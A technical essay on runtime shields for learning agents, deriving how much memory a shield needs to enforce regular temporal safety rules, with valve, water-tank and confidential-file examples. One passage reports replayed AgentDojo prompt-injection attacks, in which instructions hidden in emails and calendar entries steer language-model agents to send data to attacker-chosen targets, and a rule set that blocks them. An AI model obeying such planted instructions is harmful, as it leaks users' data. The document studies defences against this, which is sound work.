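# The Memory a Runtime Shield Needs to Enforce a Regular Temporal Specification

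## What a shield does and what it has to remember

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, it receives an observation and a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which maps situations to actions, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. This procedure does not rule out harmful actions. During learning, the agent has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and a finished policy with a high average reward may still lead to a bad action in a rare situation.

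A runtime shield is a separate program that monitors each step of an agent's run and restricts the agent's next action so that the run never violates a stated specification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware. Such a shield is a small component attached to a design too complex to verify, and it corrects the design's outputs only when they would break a critical rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents. In both cases an algorithm computes the shield in advance, without using the internal workings of the design or agent. For a learning agent, the algorithm needs the specification and a model of the agent's surroundings, called the plant here. The plant is a graph whose states describe the surroundings and whose transitions describe what each action may lead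 to.

A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the first kind is easy to build because several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. It adds that the second kind works with any algorithm, but a careless version slows exploration and makes it harder to link an action to its reward. The two kinds need similar memory, since both must work out which actions are safe now. The second kind also needs a fixed rule for choosing the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary safe action, while *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) studies replacements that maximise a measure of fitness, such as robustness, for shields whose observations arrive late.

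### Rules about the order of events

Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Two of their rules require that the roads never have green together and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A truth table is enough to enforce these, because the current input and the proposed lights determine whether a correction is needed. The third rule requires a moment of red for both roads before green passes from one to the other. Under this rule, green for the farm road is acceptable after some histories and forbidden after others, so the shield has to remember which road, if any, had green last.

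The specification refers to events, which are labels on the steps of the plant. Every violation of a safety specification occurs after finitely many events, and no later event can undo it. A set of forbidden finite event sequences therefore defines the specification, and a run is safe if it does not begin with any of them. The specification is regular if a deterministic finite automaton can recognise the forbidden sequences. This automaton has finitely many states and reads one event at a time, and its current state and the event determine its next state. It has a violation state that it never leaves.

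A rule from Alshiekh and colleagues serves as an example: once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds. Suppose that each second produces one event, "open" or "close", according to the setting of the valve. In linear temporal logic, a common notation for such specifications, the rule is

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)),

where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If the valve is closed in one second and open in the next, it must be open in the two seconds after that as well. Standard algorithms turn safety formulas of this logic into automata, and the automaton for the valve needs four states besides the violation state.

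| State | History it stands for | After "open" | After "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | start of the run, or open with no time still owed | Free | Closed |
| Closed | the last event was "close" | Two owed | Closed |
| Two owed | open for one second | One owed | violation |
| One owed | open for two seconds | Free | violation |

The number four is a property of the rule itself. Let *W* be the set of infinite event sequences that satisfy a specification, and let *w* be a finite history. The residual of *w* is the set of infinite continuations that are still acceptable after it:

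*w*⁻¹*W* = { *v* : *wv* ∈ *W* }.

Two histories with the same residual have the same acceptable continuations, so an automaton may treat them alike. If their residuals differ, some continuation is acceptable after only one of them, and an automaton that reached the same state after both would give a wrong verdict in one case. For example, opening for one second and then closing for good is acceptable from "Free" but a violation from "Closed". The residuals are thus exactly the states of the smallest deterministic automaton, and the violation state is the empty residual, which has no acceptable continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, restated in *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2022), a safety specification is regular if and only if it has finitely many residuals.

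Several rules can share one shield. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) describes the usual method, the synchronous product, which combines the rules' automata in parallel and accepts a run only if every automaton accepts it. The number of states in the product can grow as theSizes of the individual automata multiplied together, which is one reason its size matters.

### Building the shield

A program that steps in only when the next event would complete a forbidden sequence may step in too late. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, raise this objection to older enforcement methods based only on the observed run. The problem arises when the valve feeds a water tank, as in an example from Alshiekh and colleagues. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, a closed one lets in nothing, and the outflow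 is between zero and one litre a second. The agent sets the valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, which in their model means that the level stays between 1 and 99 litres.

The construction starts by combining the plant and the automaton into one graph. Each state of this product is a pair, such as "94 litres, Closed". Each step of the plant changes the water level and updates the automaton's state according to the event it reads. Every pair in which a rule has been broken counts as unsafe, which turns a condition on whole histories into a condition on single states of a larger graph.

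Next, everything outside the agent's control goes to an imaginary opponent who wants a violation. The agent chooses "open" or "close", and the opponent then chooses any inflow and outflow that the model permits. The result is a safety game, a two-player game on a graph in which one player wins by avoiding the unsafe states forever. If the plant came with probabilities, they play no part at this stage, so an unlikely sequence of events weighs as much as a likely one. (Shields that limit the probability of harm relax this.)

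The third step removes the pairs from which the opponent can force a violation. It starts with the set of unsafe pairs and works backwards. It adds a pair if the opponent can answer any action by the agent with a move that leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more pairs to add. In the tank, "98 litres, One owed" is added early, because closing the valve breaks the valve rule and leaving it open lets the opponent add two litres and reach 100. Then "96 litres, Two owed" is added, because another second of inflow may lead to the previous pair. No rule has been broken at 96 litres, but the opponent can already force a violation. The pair "94 litres, Closed" is not added, because although opening the valve could lead to "96 litres, Two owed", the agent can keep it closed. The pairs that remain form the winning region, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that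 this backward search takes time linear in the size of the graph.

Finally, the shield allows every action that keeps the run in the winning region whatever the opponent does next. When the valve is closed, the shield blocks "open" at 94 litres but allows it at 93, since gaining two litres per second for three seconds brings the tank from 93 to exactly 99. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same threshold. Their full specification also requires a newly closed valve to stay closed for three seconds. The tank may lose three litres in that time, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

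Their product game has 602 states after they merge all violations into one state and all departures from the model into another. A departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, so the guarantee is conditional on the model including everything the real tank can do. The model may include more than that, but this makes the shield stricter. In one of their example states, the shield blocks "close" even though the level might hold steady and nothing would go wrong.

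The finished shield is safe, meaning that no violation can occur under it and that it leaves the agent an action wherever safety can be guaranteed. It is also the most permissive safe shield, because the opponent could force a violation after any action it blocks, so no other safe shield could allow that action. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines the same property in terms of runs, calling a strategy maximally permissive if it allows every run that any winning strategy allows.

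### Why the automaton is always enough memory

A shield's memory is measured by its number of memory states, the values in which it records the past. The current plant state is not included because the shield observes it anyway. In the construction above, the allowed actions depend only on the current pair of plant state and automaton state. From every pair in the winning region, at least one action keeps the run inside the region against all replies, and the shield can find that action from the pair alone. By induction, the run never leaves the region. The shield therefore has to store only the automaton state.

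A shield can need memory even though, by a classical result, safety games need none. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2022) explains this by distinguishing safety conditions from safety objectives. A safety *condition* marks forbidden transitions in one particular graph, and the classical result holds for these conditions. A safety *objective* forbids sequences of events without reference to any graph. The paper's proof of the upper bound for objectives uses the same steps as the shield construction. It adds the current residual to the graph, which turns the objective into a condition, and then applies the classical result to the enlarged graph. The paper also notes that the empty residual needs no memory state, because by then the game is lost. The number of non-empty residuals is therefore an upper bound on the memory of a shield, in every plant and for both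 safe and most permissive shields. For the valve rule the bound is four. Bouyer and colleagues give the same bound for regular specifications and add that structures smaller than the minimal automaton may suffice.

How much a shield must remember depends on what it can already observe. Cano and colleagues study rules about speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of a position that changes in discrete steps. A rule of order *k* (1 for speed, 2 for acceleration) constrains *k* + 1 consecutive positions. A direct product construction stores all *k* + 1, but a shield needs only *k* because it checks each action before it happens, and the possible next position supplies the last entry. Cano and colleagues prove that *k* is also necessary. One of those *k* is the current position, which is part of the plant state and so isn't counted as memory here. A speed limit therefore requires no memory,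 and an acceleration limit requires the previous position.

### Memory updated from events or from transitions

A memory consists of a finite set *M* of memory states, an initial state in *M*, and an update rule. The shield uses the current memory state and plant state to decide which actions to allow. Shields use two kinds of update rule.

A chromatic memory updates using only events, so its update rule is a function from *M* × *C* to *M*, where *C* is the set of events. The name comes from the literature on games, where events are colours on the edges of a graph. The automaton of a specification is a chromatic memory, since it runs unchanged in any plant that produces the same events. Only the table of allowed actions must be recomputed for a new plant.

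A plant-specific memory may use the individual transitions of the plant. If *E* is the set of transitions, its update rule is a function from *M* × *E* to *M*. Every transition carries an event, so a chromatic memory is a special case in which the update depends on the transition only through its event. Bouyer and colleagues, who use the older name "chaotic memory", point out the drawback that a designer has to specialise the update rule for every plant.

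The valve without the tank shows how the freedom can reduce the memory a shield needs. Suppose the plant has two states, open and closed, and the shield is the most permissive one. While the valve is open, the shield must distinguish three situations: two seconds, one second or no time still owed. A chromatic memory needs a fourth value for the closed valve, because the event "open" must lead to "two owed" from that value but does not lead there from any of the other three. A plant-specific memory needs only three values. Its update rule can set the memory to "two owed" whenever the plant moves from closed to open, so it does not matter what the memory holds while the valve is closed.

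Casares (2021), in *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata and the Chromatic Memory Requirements*, traces the distinction to the doctoral thesis of Kopczyński, who asked whether the smallest memory for a game can always be chromatic. Casares also distinguishes chromatic memory for one game from arena-independent memory, a single structure that can implement winning strategies in every game with the same objective. An update rule that reads only events can run in any plant, but it may not record enough for a safe shield there.

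### Two choices behind "the smallest shield"

The first choice is whether the shield must only be safe or must be the most permissive safe shield. The two can need very different amounts of memory. For the water tank there is a safe shield with a single memory state, which means it remembers nothing. It allows the valve to open only when the level has fallen to 1 litre, allows it to close only at 6 litres or more, and forces it to close at 98. The level rises by at most two litres a second, so it is at most 5 litres two seconds after the valve opens. A valve that is open at 6 litres has therefore been open for at least three seconds, and the shield doesn't need to count them. But this shield also prevents a lot of harmless behaviour, such as opening the valve when the tank is half full. The most permissive shield has to allow that, so at 50 litres it must allow closing if the valve has been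 open for three seconds and block it if the valve has only just opened. The level is the same in both cases, so the shield cannot use it to distinguish them.

The second choice is which plants the memory must work for. The water-level trick depends on this particular tank. With an inflow of ten litres a second, the level would pass 6 litres within the first second, and the same shield would let the valve close too early. A designer who knows the plant can exploit such regularities but has to start again when the plant changes. A memory for every plant cannot rely on them. It is a single update rule, based only on events, that is sufficient for a suitable shield in any plant where safety can be guaranteed.

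Different papers study different combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the most permissive shield for a given plant model. Bouyer and colleagues look for a chromatic memory that suffices in every plant, and require only that the resulting strategy be safe. Colcombet and colleagues also require only safety, but they determine how many memory states suffice in every plant when the update rule may differ from one plant to the next. For the valve rule alone, the shields described above need one, three or four memory states.

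## A two-event rule: no sending after reading a confidential file

The valve shields differ only when combined with a particular tank. A smaller rule shows the difference between a safe shield and the most permissive one with almost no plant. An agent can read a confidential file and send messages, but once it has read the file, it must not send anything. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses this rule to introduce automata for security policies, and suggests it as a way to stop downloaded Java programs from leaking data. Similar rules now apply to agents built on large language models, which act on other software through tool calls. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that may not issue a refund before an approval. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C,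 which enforces such constraints while the model is still generating its tool call.

The rule is meant to keep the file's contents from leaking, but it also blocks later messages that have nothing to do with the file. Even the most permissive shield blocks these messages, because the rule forbids them. Schneider points out that whether information flows from one place to another in a run depends on what could have happened in other runs. A program that watches a single run therefore cannot enforce "no leaks" exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule like this one.

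### Two residuals, one inside the other

Let *r* stand for reading the file, *s* for sending a message and *i* for any other event. In linear temporal logic the rule is G(*r* → G ¬*s*), which means that once the agent reads the file, it never sends a message. The set *W* of infinite event sequences that satisfy this rule has three residuals.

| History so far | Acceptable continuations |
|---|---|
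| no *r* yet | *W*, all sequences without an *s* after an *r* |
| an *r*, and no *s* after it | *R*, all sequences of *r* and *i* |
| an *s* after an *r* | none |

A sequence in *R* contains no *s*, so it also belongs to *W*. Sending once and then doing other things forever is in *W* but not in *R*. The two non-empty residuals therefore form a chain, with *R* strictly inside *W*. The only fact about the past that matters is whether the agent has read the file, not how often it did so or what it sent beforehand.

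The smallest automaton has one state for each residual. The state "Clean" corresponds to *W* and "Read" to *R*. Schneider's diagram has only these two states. His automata reject any input for which they have no transition, so they need no separate violation state.

The ban on refunds before approval also has two non-empty residuals. Before the approval, the acceptable continuations are those in which no refund occurs before an approval. Afterwards, every continuation is acceptable. These residuals also form a chain, but a run moves from the smaller one to the larger one. The agent therefore gains permission to issue refunds, whereas reading the file removes its permission to send.

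### What a shield can do without memory

In a plant with a single state where the agent can always choose *r*, *s* or *i*, a shield without memory must allow the same set of events at every step. It can safely allow {*r*, *i*}, because the agent then never sends, or {*s*, *i*}, because the agent then never reads. If it allows all three, the agent can read and then send.

Any set with both *r* and *s* permits that violation, so the largest safe sets are {*r*, *i*} and {*s*, *i*}. Neither contains the other, so no safe shield without memory is at least as permissive as both. An agent that has to summarise the file for someone at the same computer needs the shield that allows reading, while one that answers routine mail needs the shield that allows sending.

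Combining the two shields by allowing every action that either allows gives the unsafe set {*r*, *s*, *i*}. The shield that allows {*s*, *i*} can safely permit sending only because no read happens under it. The combined shield also permits sending after a read. Adding a second memory state solves this problem.

| Memory state | Allowed events | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | *r*, *s*, *i* | Read after *r*, otherwise Clean |
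| Read | *r*, *i* | Read |

This shield allows every run that obeys the rule and no others, so it is the most permissive safe shield. A shield with only one memory state cannot do this, because it must allow *s* at the start and block it after *r*, and the plant state is the same both times.

The second state lets the shield allow more event sequences. Over *n* steps, each of the two memoryless shields allows 2ⁿ sequences, while the most permissive shield allows 2ⁿ + *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹. The first term counts the sequences without *r*, and the second counts those with a first *r* at one of the *n* steps and two choices at each of the others. For ten steps, this is 6,144 sequences instead of 1,024. The additional sequences include all those in which the agent first sends and later reads, such as asking a colleague for the file's location and then opening it.

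Schneider describes the same trade-off for security policies in general. Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety rule, so a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but it may stop harmless runs. In the extreme case, the stricter policy forbids everything. A safe shield cannot do that, since it must leave the agent an action wherever the agent can still stay safe, but a shield that allows only *i* is still safe in this plant. Safety alone is therefore a weak requirement. For this rule, one memory state is enough for a safe shield in every plant, because the residuals form a chain. This follows from a theorem of Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, covered in the next section.

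### One memory state for each non-empty residual

The read/send rule has two non-empty residuals, and its most permissive shield needs two memory states. More generally, for any regular safety specification with *N* non-empty residuals, the smallest chromatic memory that supports the most permissive shield in every plant has *N* states.

*N* states are enough because the shield can store the current residual, as in the construction for the water tank. A proof by contradiction shows that fewer than *N* states are not enough. Suppose the memory is in the same state after two histories *u* and *w* with different non-empty residuals. Because the residuals differ, we can name the histories so that some infinite sequence *x* is acceptable after *u* but not after *w*. Since the residual of *w* is not empty, some sequence *y* is acceptable after *w*. The proof uses these sequences to build the following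 plant.

1. From the start, the opponent chooses one of two paths. One produces the events of *u*, the other the events of *w*.
2. Both paths end in the same plant state *p*.
3. At *p* the agent chooses between two exits. One leads to the events of *x* and the other to the events of *y*, with no further choices.

After *u*, the most permissive shield must allow the exit to *x*, because the run *ux* satisfies the specification. After *w*, it must block that exit, because *wx* violates the specification and the agent can still avoid a violation by exiting to *y*. The plant state is *p* in both cases. If the memory state were also the same, the shield would allow the same exits after both runs, so the memory must distinguish *u* from *w*.

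The exit to *y* is necessary because without it the agent could not stay safe after *w*, and the definition of a safe shield would impose no requirement there. The plant can be finite because, for a finite automaton, we can always choose *x* and *y* that end in a repeating cycle. If one of the histories is empty, the plant starts in *p*, and the other history becomes a loop that the agent may take from *p* back to *p*. For the read/send rule, *u* is the empty history and *w* is a single *r*. The sequence *x* starts with *s* and continues with *i* forever, and *y* consists of *i* alone. Merging the states of this construction gives the plant with one state.

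A plant-specific memory needs just as many states in the worst case. In one possible plant, *N* histories, one for each non-empty residual, all end at *p*, which has an exit for every pair of histories and a safe exit for each history. The shield has to allow a different set of exits after each history, so it needs *N* memory states even if its update rule can use individual transitions. In the valve without the tank, three states could replace four because individual transitions carried useful information.

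Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar argument to justify every action their shields block. For each one, they construct another environment that fits both the observations and the model, and in which the action has a positive probability of leading to a violation. This shows that the block is necessary. The argument above also varies the environment, but does so to show that a memory state is necessary.

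*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) offers a close parallel in Muller games, where the winner depends on the set of states that a run visits infinitely often. It converts such a game into a safety game by keeping scores that measure the opponent's progress, and the player wins by never letting a score reach 3. Instead of storing exact scores, the player's memory can round them up to the worst cases that occur under a chosen strategy, which form an antichain. Neider and colleagues note that these worst cases do not suffice for a permissive strategy, which must include everything that other score-bounding strategies allow, so they use every state in the winning region as a memory state. Rounding up in the read/send example means treating every history as if the agent had already read the file, which gives the shield that allows {*r*, *i*}. This shield is safe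 because it never underestimates the danger, but it also blocks harmless sends before the agent has read the file.

### Finding the smallest memory by minimisation

Since the required memory states are the non-empty residuals, the standard procedure for minimising an automaton finds them. Suppose a designer has written an automaton for the read/send rule with one state too many: "Start" before any send or read, "Sent" after a send without a read, "Read" after a read, and a violation state. The procedure first finds any other state from which every continuation leads to a violation and merges it with the violation state, but this automaton has none. It then sorts the states into groups and splits a group whenever an event takes two of its members to different groups.

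The procedure starts with the violation state in one group and all other states in another. From "Read", the event *s* leads to the violation state, but from "Start" and "Sent" it leads to "Sent", so "Read" gets its own group. Each event then takes "Start" and "Sent" to the same group, so the procedure stops. The designer can merge "Start" and "Sent" into "Clean" and drop the violation state. For an automaton with *m* states and *k* events, each round examines *km* transitions and there are at most *m* rounds, so the running time is polynomial.

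The smallest memory is also unique, except for the names of its states and what it does after an event has broken the rule, when its behavior no longer matters. In any sufficient memory, all rule-abiding histories that lead to the same state have the same residual, by the argument with the two exits. If the memory has only *N* states, each state therefore matches exactly one residual, and the updates must match as well.

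Minimisation works because the designer of the most permissive shield has no choice about which behaviour to allow. The shield can merge two histories if they have the same residual and must separate them otherwise. A shield that only has to be safe may also block harmless behaviour. Which behaviour it blocks determines which histories it can merge, so a search for the smallest such shield has to compare many combinations of these choices. Neider and colleagues mention a related obstacle within a single game, where deciding whether some winning strategy visits at most *k* states is NP-complete.

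### Monitors that only watch

A passive monitor reads the events of a run and reports violations but can't prevent them. Its smallest deterministic machine is the same automaton, since merging two different residuals would give a wrong verdict on some run. A one-state monitor can't handle the read/send rule, because it would give the same verdict on every *s*, whether or not a read came before it. A safe shield can work with one state in the same plant because it can restrict which events happen, for example by never letting the agent read, while the monitor must give a correct verdict on any run that occurs.

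The most permissive shield needs no more memory than a monitor, even though it plans ahead. An algorithm does the planning before the run by computing a table of allowed actions from the plant. Suppose that the computer automatically sends a log message after every read, and the agent cannot stop it. A monitor reports the violation when the message goes out, but a shield has to block the read because it cannot block the message. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds into Schneider's framework this distinction between actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent and those it can only observe. The automaton is the same in either case. If the agent can always choose a harmless *i*, the table is trivial, and the most permissive shield blocks any event that would take the automaton to the violation state.

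The same machine can block tool calls during a run and score recorded runs, so Xiao and colleagues compile each rule once and use the result for both. They prove that, for safety rules, whenever the assumptions about the environment hold, a completed run fails if and only if the live check would have failed at some point during the run.

They also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attacker hides instructions in emails, calendar entries and other texts that an agent reads. One of their rule sets refines the read/send rule. It blocks a call with outside effects if the call's target, such as a recipient's address, came from a text the agent had read, was not named by the user, and was not among the legitimate targets for the task. In the recordings of 22 language models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The replay stops at the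 first blocked call, so it cannot show what the agent would have tried next. The rule set also relied on the benchmark's reference data to decide which targets were legitimate, and a deployed system would need another source for that information. The number of automaton states does not measure all of the system's memory, because the system also keeps past events, context and counters outside the automata and consults them at each step.

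### The cost of writing the rule in temporal logic

The formula G(*r* → G ¬*s*) is short and its automaton is small, but longer formulas can have far larger automata. Ten copies of the rule, each with its own file and forbidden recipient, make a formula only about ten times as long. But the agent may have read any subset of the ten files, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 non-empty residuals.

The growth can be faster still. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, determine how large an automaton must be to recognise every finite history that already makes a violation certain. For a safety formula of length *n*, they prove an upper bound of

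2^(2^O(*n*))

and give a family of formulas that require

2^(2^Ω(√*n*)).

Here O(*n*) means at most a constant multiple of *n*, and Ω(√*n*) means at least a constant multiple of √*n*. Both bounds are doubly exponential. For deterministic automata and temporal-logic formulas in general, later work raised the lower bound to 2^(2^Ω(*n*)), which matches the upper bound.

In their hard formulas, a system writes words of *k* bits, separated by a marker, and may at some point give a signal. Immediately after the first signal, it must write a *k*-bit word that it has not written before. To check that word, an automaton has to remember which of the 2ᵏ possible words have already appeared, and there are 2^(2ᵏ) possible sets. For five-bit words, this is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The formula is much shorter because it only has to describe how one earlier word could match the new one, bit by bit. Referring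 to the bit *j* steps ahead takes *j* "next" operators, so the formula's length grows with *k*², which is why the lower bound contains a square root.

Kupferman and Vardi show that this bound also holds for nondeterministic automata, which can guess and are often much smaller than deterministic ones. Once all 2ᵏ words have appeared, no new word is left, so the signal alone makes a violation certain. To recognise when this happens, even a nondeterministic automaton has to keep track of which words have appeared.

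For the most permissive shield, the lower bound applies directly, since each set of used words has its own non-empty residual. Storing one of these memory states takes only 2ᵏ bits, one for each possible word, so a program can update it during a run without listing all the states. Xiao and colleagues' checker similarly avoids building the full automaton by storing a formula for what remains to be satisfied and rewriting it after each event. In the read/send example, the stored formula gains the condition G ¬*s* after the first read and becomes false if the agent then sends. A shield that plans ahead is less able to avoid listing the states, because it has to solve a game on pairs of plant states and memory states, and in the worst case that game contains every pair.

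Rewriting can also detect a violation late, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(*p* ∨ (X*q* ∧ X¬*q*)), which requires that at every step either *p* holds, or *q* both holds and fails to hold at the next step. The second option is impossible, so the rule is violated as soon as *p* fails, but a checker that misses the contradiction detects the violation one step later. For a passive monitor this means a late report, but a program that blocks only the final forbidden event may act too late. A shield built by solving the game avoids this delay, because the backward search also removes states where a violation is unavoidable but the automaton has not yet registered it.

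## A four-event rule that needs two, three or six memory states

For the read/send rule, a safe shield needs no memory because one residual lies inside the other. Colcombet and colleagues use a slightly different rule to show when a shield does need memory. The events are *a*, *b* and *c*, and a run must not contain both *a* and *b*. After an *a*, the acceptable continuations are the sequences without *b*, and after a *b*, they are the sequences without *a*, so neither set contains the other.

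In their plant, the opponent produces *a* or *b*, and the agent must then also produce *a* or *b*, staying safe only if it repeats the opponent's choice. The plant state is the same after either choice by the opponent, so even a safe shield needs two memory states. Under the read/send rule, a shield without a record of the past can still stay safe by forbidding messages, but here each action is wrong after one of the two histories. The most permissive shield needs three memory states for this rule, since the empty history has a residual of its own.

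### The rule and its seven automaton states

Bouyer and colleagues combine two such pairs in one rule with the events *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A run violates the rule if it contains both *a* and *b*, in either order, and afterwards both *c* and *d*, in either order. For example, *a* and *b* could be opening two files, and *c* and *d* writing to two outside recipients. Once the agent has opened both files, it may write to at most one of the recipients, not counting messages it sent earlier.

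The smallest automaton has seven states, written here in capitals to distinguish them from the events.

| State | What has happened | After *a* | After *b* | After *c* | After *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init | neither *a* nor *b* | A | B | Init | Init |
| A | *a* but no *b* | A | AB | A | A |
| B | *b* but no *a* | AB | B | B | B |
| AB | both, and since then neither *c* nor *d* | AB | AB | C | D |
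| C | both, and since then *c* but no *d* | C | C | C | violation |
| D | both, and since then *d* but no *c* | D | D | violation | D |
| violation | both, and since then both *c* and *d* | violation | violation | violation | violation |

From C, the acceptable continuations are the sequences without *d*, and from D they are those without *c*. From AB, a continuation is acceptable if it lacks at least one of *c* and *d*, so the residual of AB is the union of the residuals of C and D. The residuals of A and B are larger still, because a violation from either state requires another event first. Init has the largest residual. Only two pairs are incomparable, A with B and C with D. For example, repeating *a*, *c*, *d* forever is acceptable from A but not from B, and repeating *b*, *c*, *d* forever is acceptable from B but not from A.

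Six of the seven residuals are non-empty, so the most permissive shield needs six memory states. A shield that only has to be safe needs fewer, and the number depends on what its update rule may read.

### Two memory states if the update rule can use transitions

Colcombet and colleagues prove that, when the memory can be designed for a specific plant, a safe shield in the worst plant needs as many memory states as there are residuals in the largest antichain. For the four-event rule, the largest antichains are {A, B} and {C, D}, so the shield needs two states in the worst plant. When the residuals form a chain, as they do for the read/send rule, one state is enough.

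The proof that this many states are enough uses pairs of a plant state *v* and a residual *L*. A pair is winnable if the agent can guarantee from *v* that the remaining events form a sequence in *L*. It stays winnable if *L* is replaced by a residual that contains it, because the agent can act as before, so only the smallest winnable residuals at each plant state matter. None of these contains another, so they form an antichain, and there are at most *K* of them, where *K* is the size of the largest antichain.

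The proof numbers these residuals separately at each plant state, as *L*₁(*v*), *L*₂(*v*) and so on. Memory state *i* at *v* stands for *L*ᵢ(*v*), and the agent takes an action that is safe for this residual. If the plant then moves to *v*′ with event *e*, what remains of *L*ᵢ(*v*) after *e* is winnable at *v*′. It therefore contains one of the smallest winnable residuals there, say *L*ⱼ(*v*′), and the memory moves to *j*. By induction, the true residual always contains the one in memory, so the true residual is never empty and no violation occurs. The choice of *j* depends on *v*, *v*′ and *e*, so this memory is plant-specific.

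For the lower bound, take *K* histories *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ whose residuals form an antichain. For any two of these histories, *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ, some continuation *u*ᵢⱼ is acceptable after *w*ᵢ but not after *w*ⱼ. In the plant that Colcombet and colleagues build, the opponent produces one of the histories, which all lead to the same plant state. The agent then picks a number *i* from 1 to *K*, and the opponent continues with any *u*ᵢⱼ for that *i*. The agent stays safe by naming the history that occurred. With fewer than *K* memory states, the agent names the same number after two different histories. That number is wrong for at least one of them, and the opponent can then choose a continuation that violates the rule.

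The theorem also gives the memory for rules with many events. Suppose at least one of *k* events must never occur, which for *k* = 2 is the rule about *a* and *b*. Each non-empty residual corresponds to the set of events seen so far, which can be any set except the full one. The largest antichain consists of all sets with half of the events, rounded down if *k* is odd. For ten events, a safe shield needs 252 memory states and the most permissive one needs 1,023. *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets* (2026) studies the same player's memory and also lets that memory read transitions. A memory that reads transitions can simulate one that reads only colours with the same number of states, but the four-event rule shows that the reverse does not hold.

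### When a memory that reads only events is enough

A chromatic memory suffices for a rule if, in every plant, the agent has a safe strategy that uses this memory. Bouyer and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when any two histories that lead to the same memory state have comparable residuals, a property they call strong monotony. Equivalently, the memory suffices if and only if, for each memory state *m*, the set Γₘ of residuals that can occur together with *m* is a chain.

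A plant with two starting states shows that the condition is necessary. Suppose the histories *u* and *w* lead to the same memory state, but neither residual contains the other. Then some continuation *x* is acceptable after *u* but not *w*, and some continuation *y* is acceptable after *w* but not *u*. In the plant, the events of *u* lead from one starting state to a plant state *p*, and the events of *w* lead from the other to *p*. At *p*, the agent chooses between an exit that produces *x* and one that produces *y*. Its memory state is the same in both cases, so it takes the same exit and violates the rule from one of the starting states.

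The proof for the most permissive shield used a similar plant, but in that plant *y* could be acceptable after both histories. A safe shield can then always choose *y*, so it needs to remember which history occurred only if their residuals are incomparable. The new plant is finite for a regular rule and has no opponent. Bouyer and colleagues conclude that a memory that suffices in all finite plants without an opponent also suffices in every other plant, including infinite ones.

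To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose that every Γₘ is a chain. At plant state *v* and memory state *m*, the residuals in Γₘ that are winnable from *v* form a finite chain, so the agent takes an action that is safe for the smallest of them.

The proof shows by induction that the true residual is always among the winnable ones.

1. At the start, the true residual is the whole specification. It belongs to the set of the initial memory state, and it is winnable because the agent starts where it can guarantee safety.
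2. Suppose the true residual is winnable at some step. It then contains the smallest winnable one, so an action that is safe for the smallest residual is also safe for the true one.
3. After the next event, the true residual is therefore still winnable. It also belongs to the set of the new memory state, because the automaton and the memory have read the same event.

The empty residual is never winnable, so the run never violates the rule. The agent doesn't need to know the true residual, because a strategy that wins from the hardest winnable residual in the chain also wins from every other winnable one.

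For the read/send rule, this strategy acts as if the agent had already read the file, unless the plant state leaves no choice but to send. The pair of that state and "Read" is not winnable, so the strategy acts as if the residual were "Clean". If the run started in a winnable state, the true residual must then be "Clean".

### Three states are enough, and two are not

Bouyer and colleagues give a three-state chromatic memory for the four-event rule. It starts in *m*₁, and any event not listed in the last column leaves the memory unchanged.

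| Memory state | Residuals that can occur with it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | Init, A | to *m*₂ after *b* |
| *m*₂ | B, AB, D, violation | to *m*₃ after *c* |
| *m*₃ | B, AB, C, violation | to *m*₂ after *d* |

The memory is in *m*₁ if no *b* has occurred. Once a *b* has occurred, the memory is in *m*₃ if the latest *c* or *d* since then was a *c*, and in *m*₂ otherwise. It never records whether *a* has occurred. For instance, the histories *abc* and *bca* both lead to *m*₃, although the automaton is in C after the first and in AB after the second. This is harmless because the residual of C is contained in that of AB. The residuals in each row of the table form a chain, so the memory suffices.

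Bouyer and colleagues state that two states are not enough and leave the reader to check the cases, but a short argument is enough. The histories *a*, *ac* and *ad* lead the automaton to A, while *b*, *bc* and *bd* lead it to B. A sufficient memory must separate each of the first three from each of the last three. If it has only two states, the first three histories share one state and the last three share the other, so *c* and *d* change neither state. But then *abc* and *abd* lead to the same memory state, although the residuals of C and D are incomparable.

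The argument also yields a single plant in which every chromatic memory with two states fails. The opponent chooses one of eight routes, each named here by the events it produces. Routes *a*, *ac*, *ad*, *b*, *bc* and *bd* end in a plant state *P*, and routes *abc* and *abd* end in a plant state *R*. At *P*, the agent makes its only choice, between *a* and *b*, and the plant then alternates between *c* and *d* forever. At *R*, the agent chooses between *c* forever and *d* forever. It must repeat the first event of its route at *P* and the last event at *R*.

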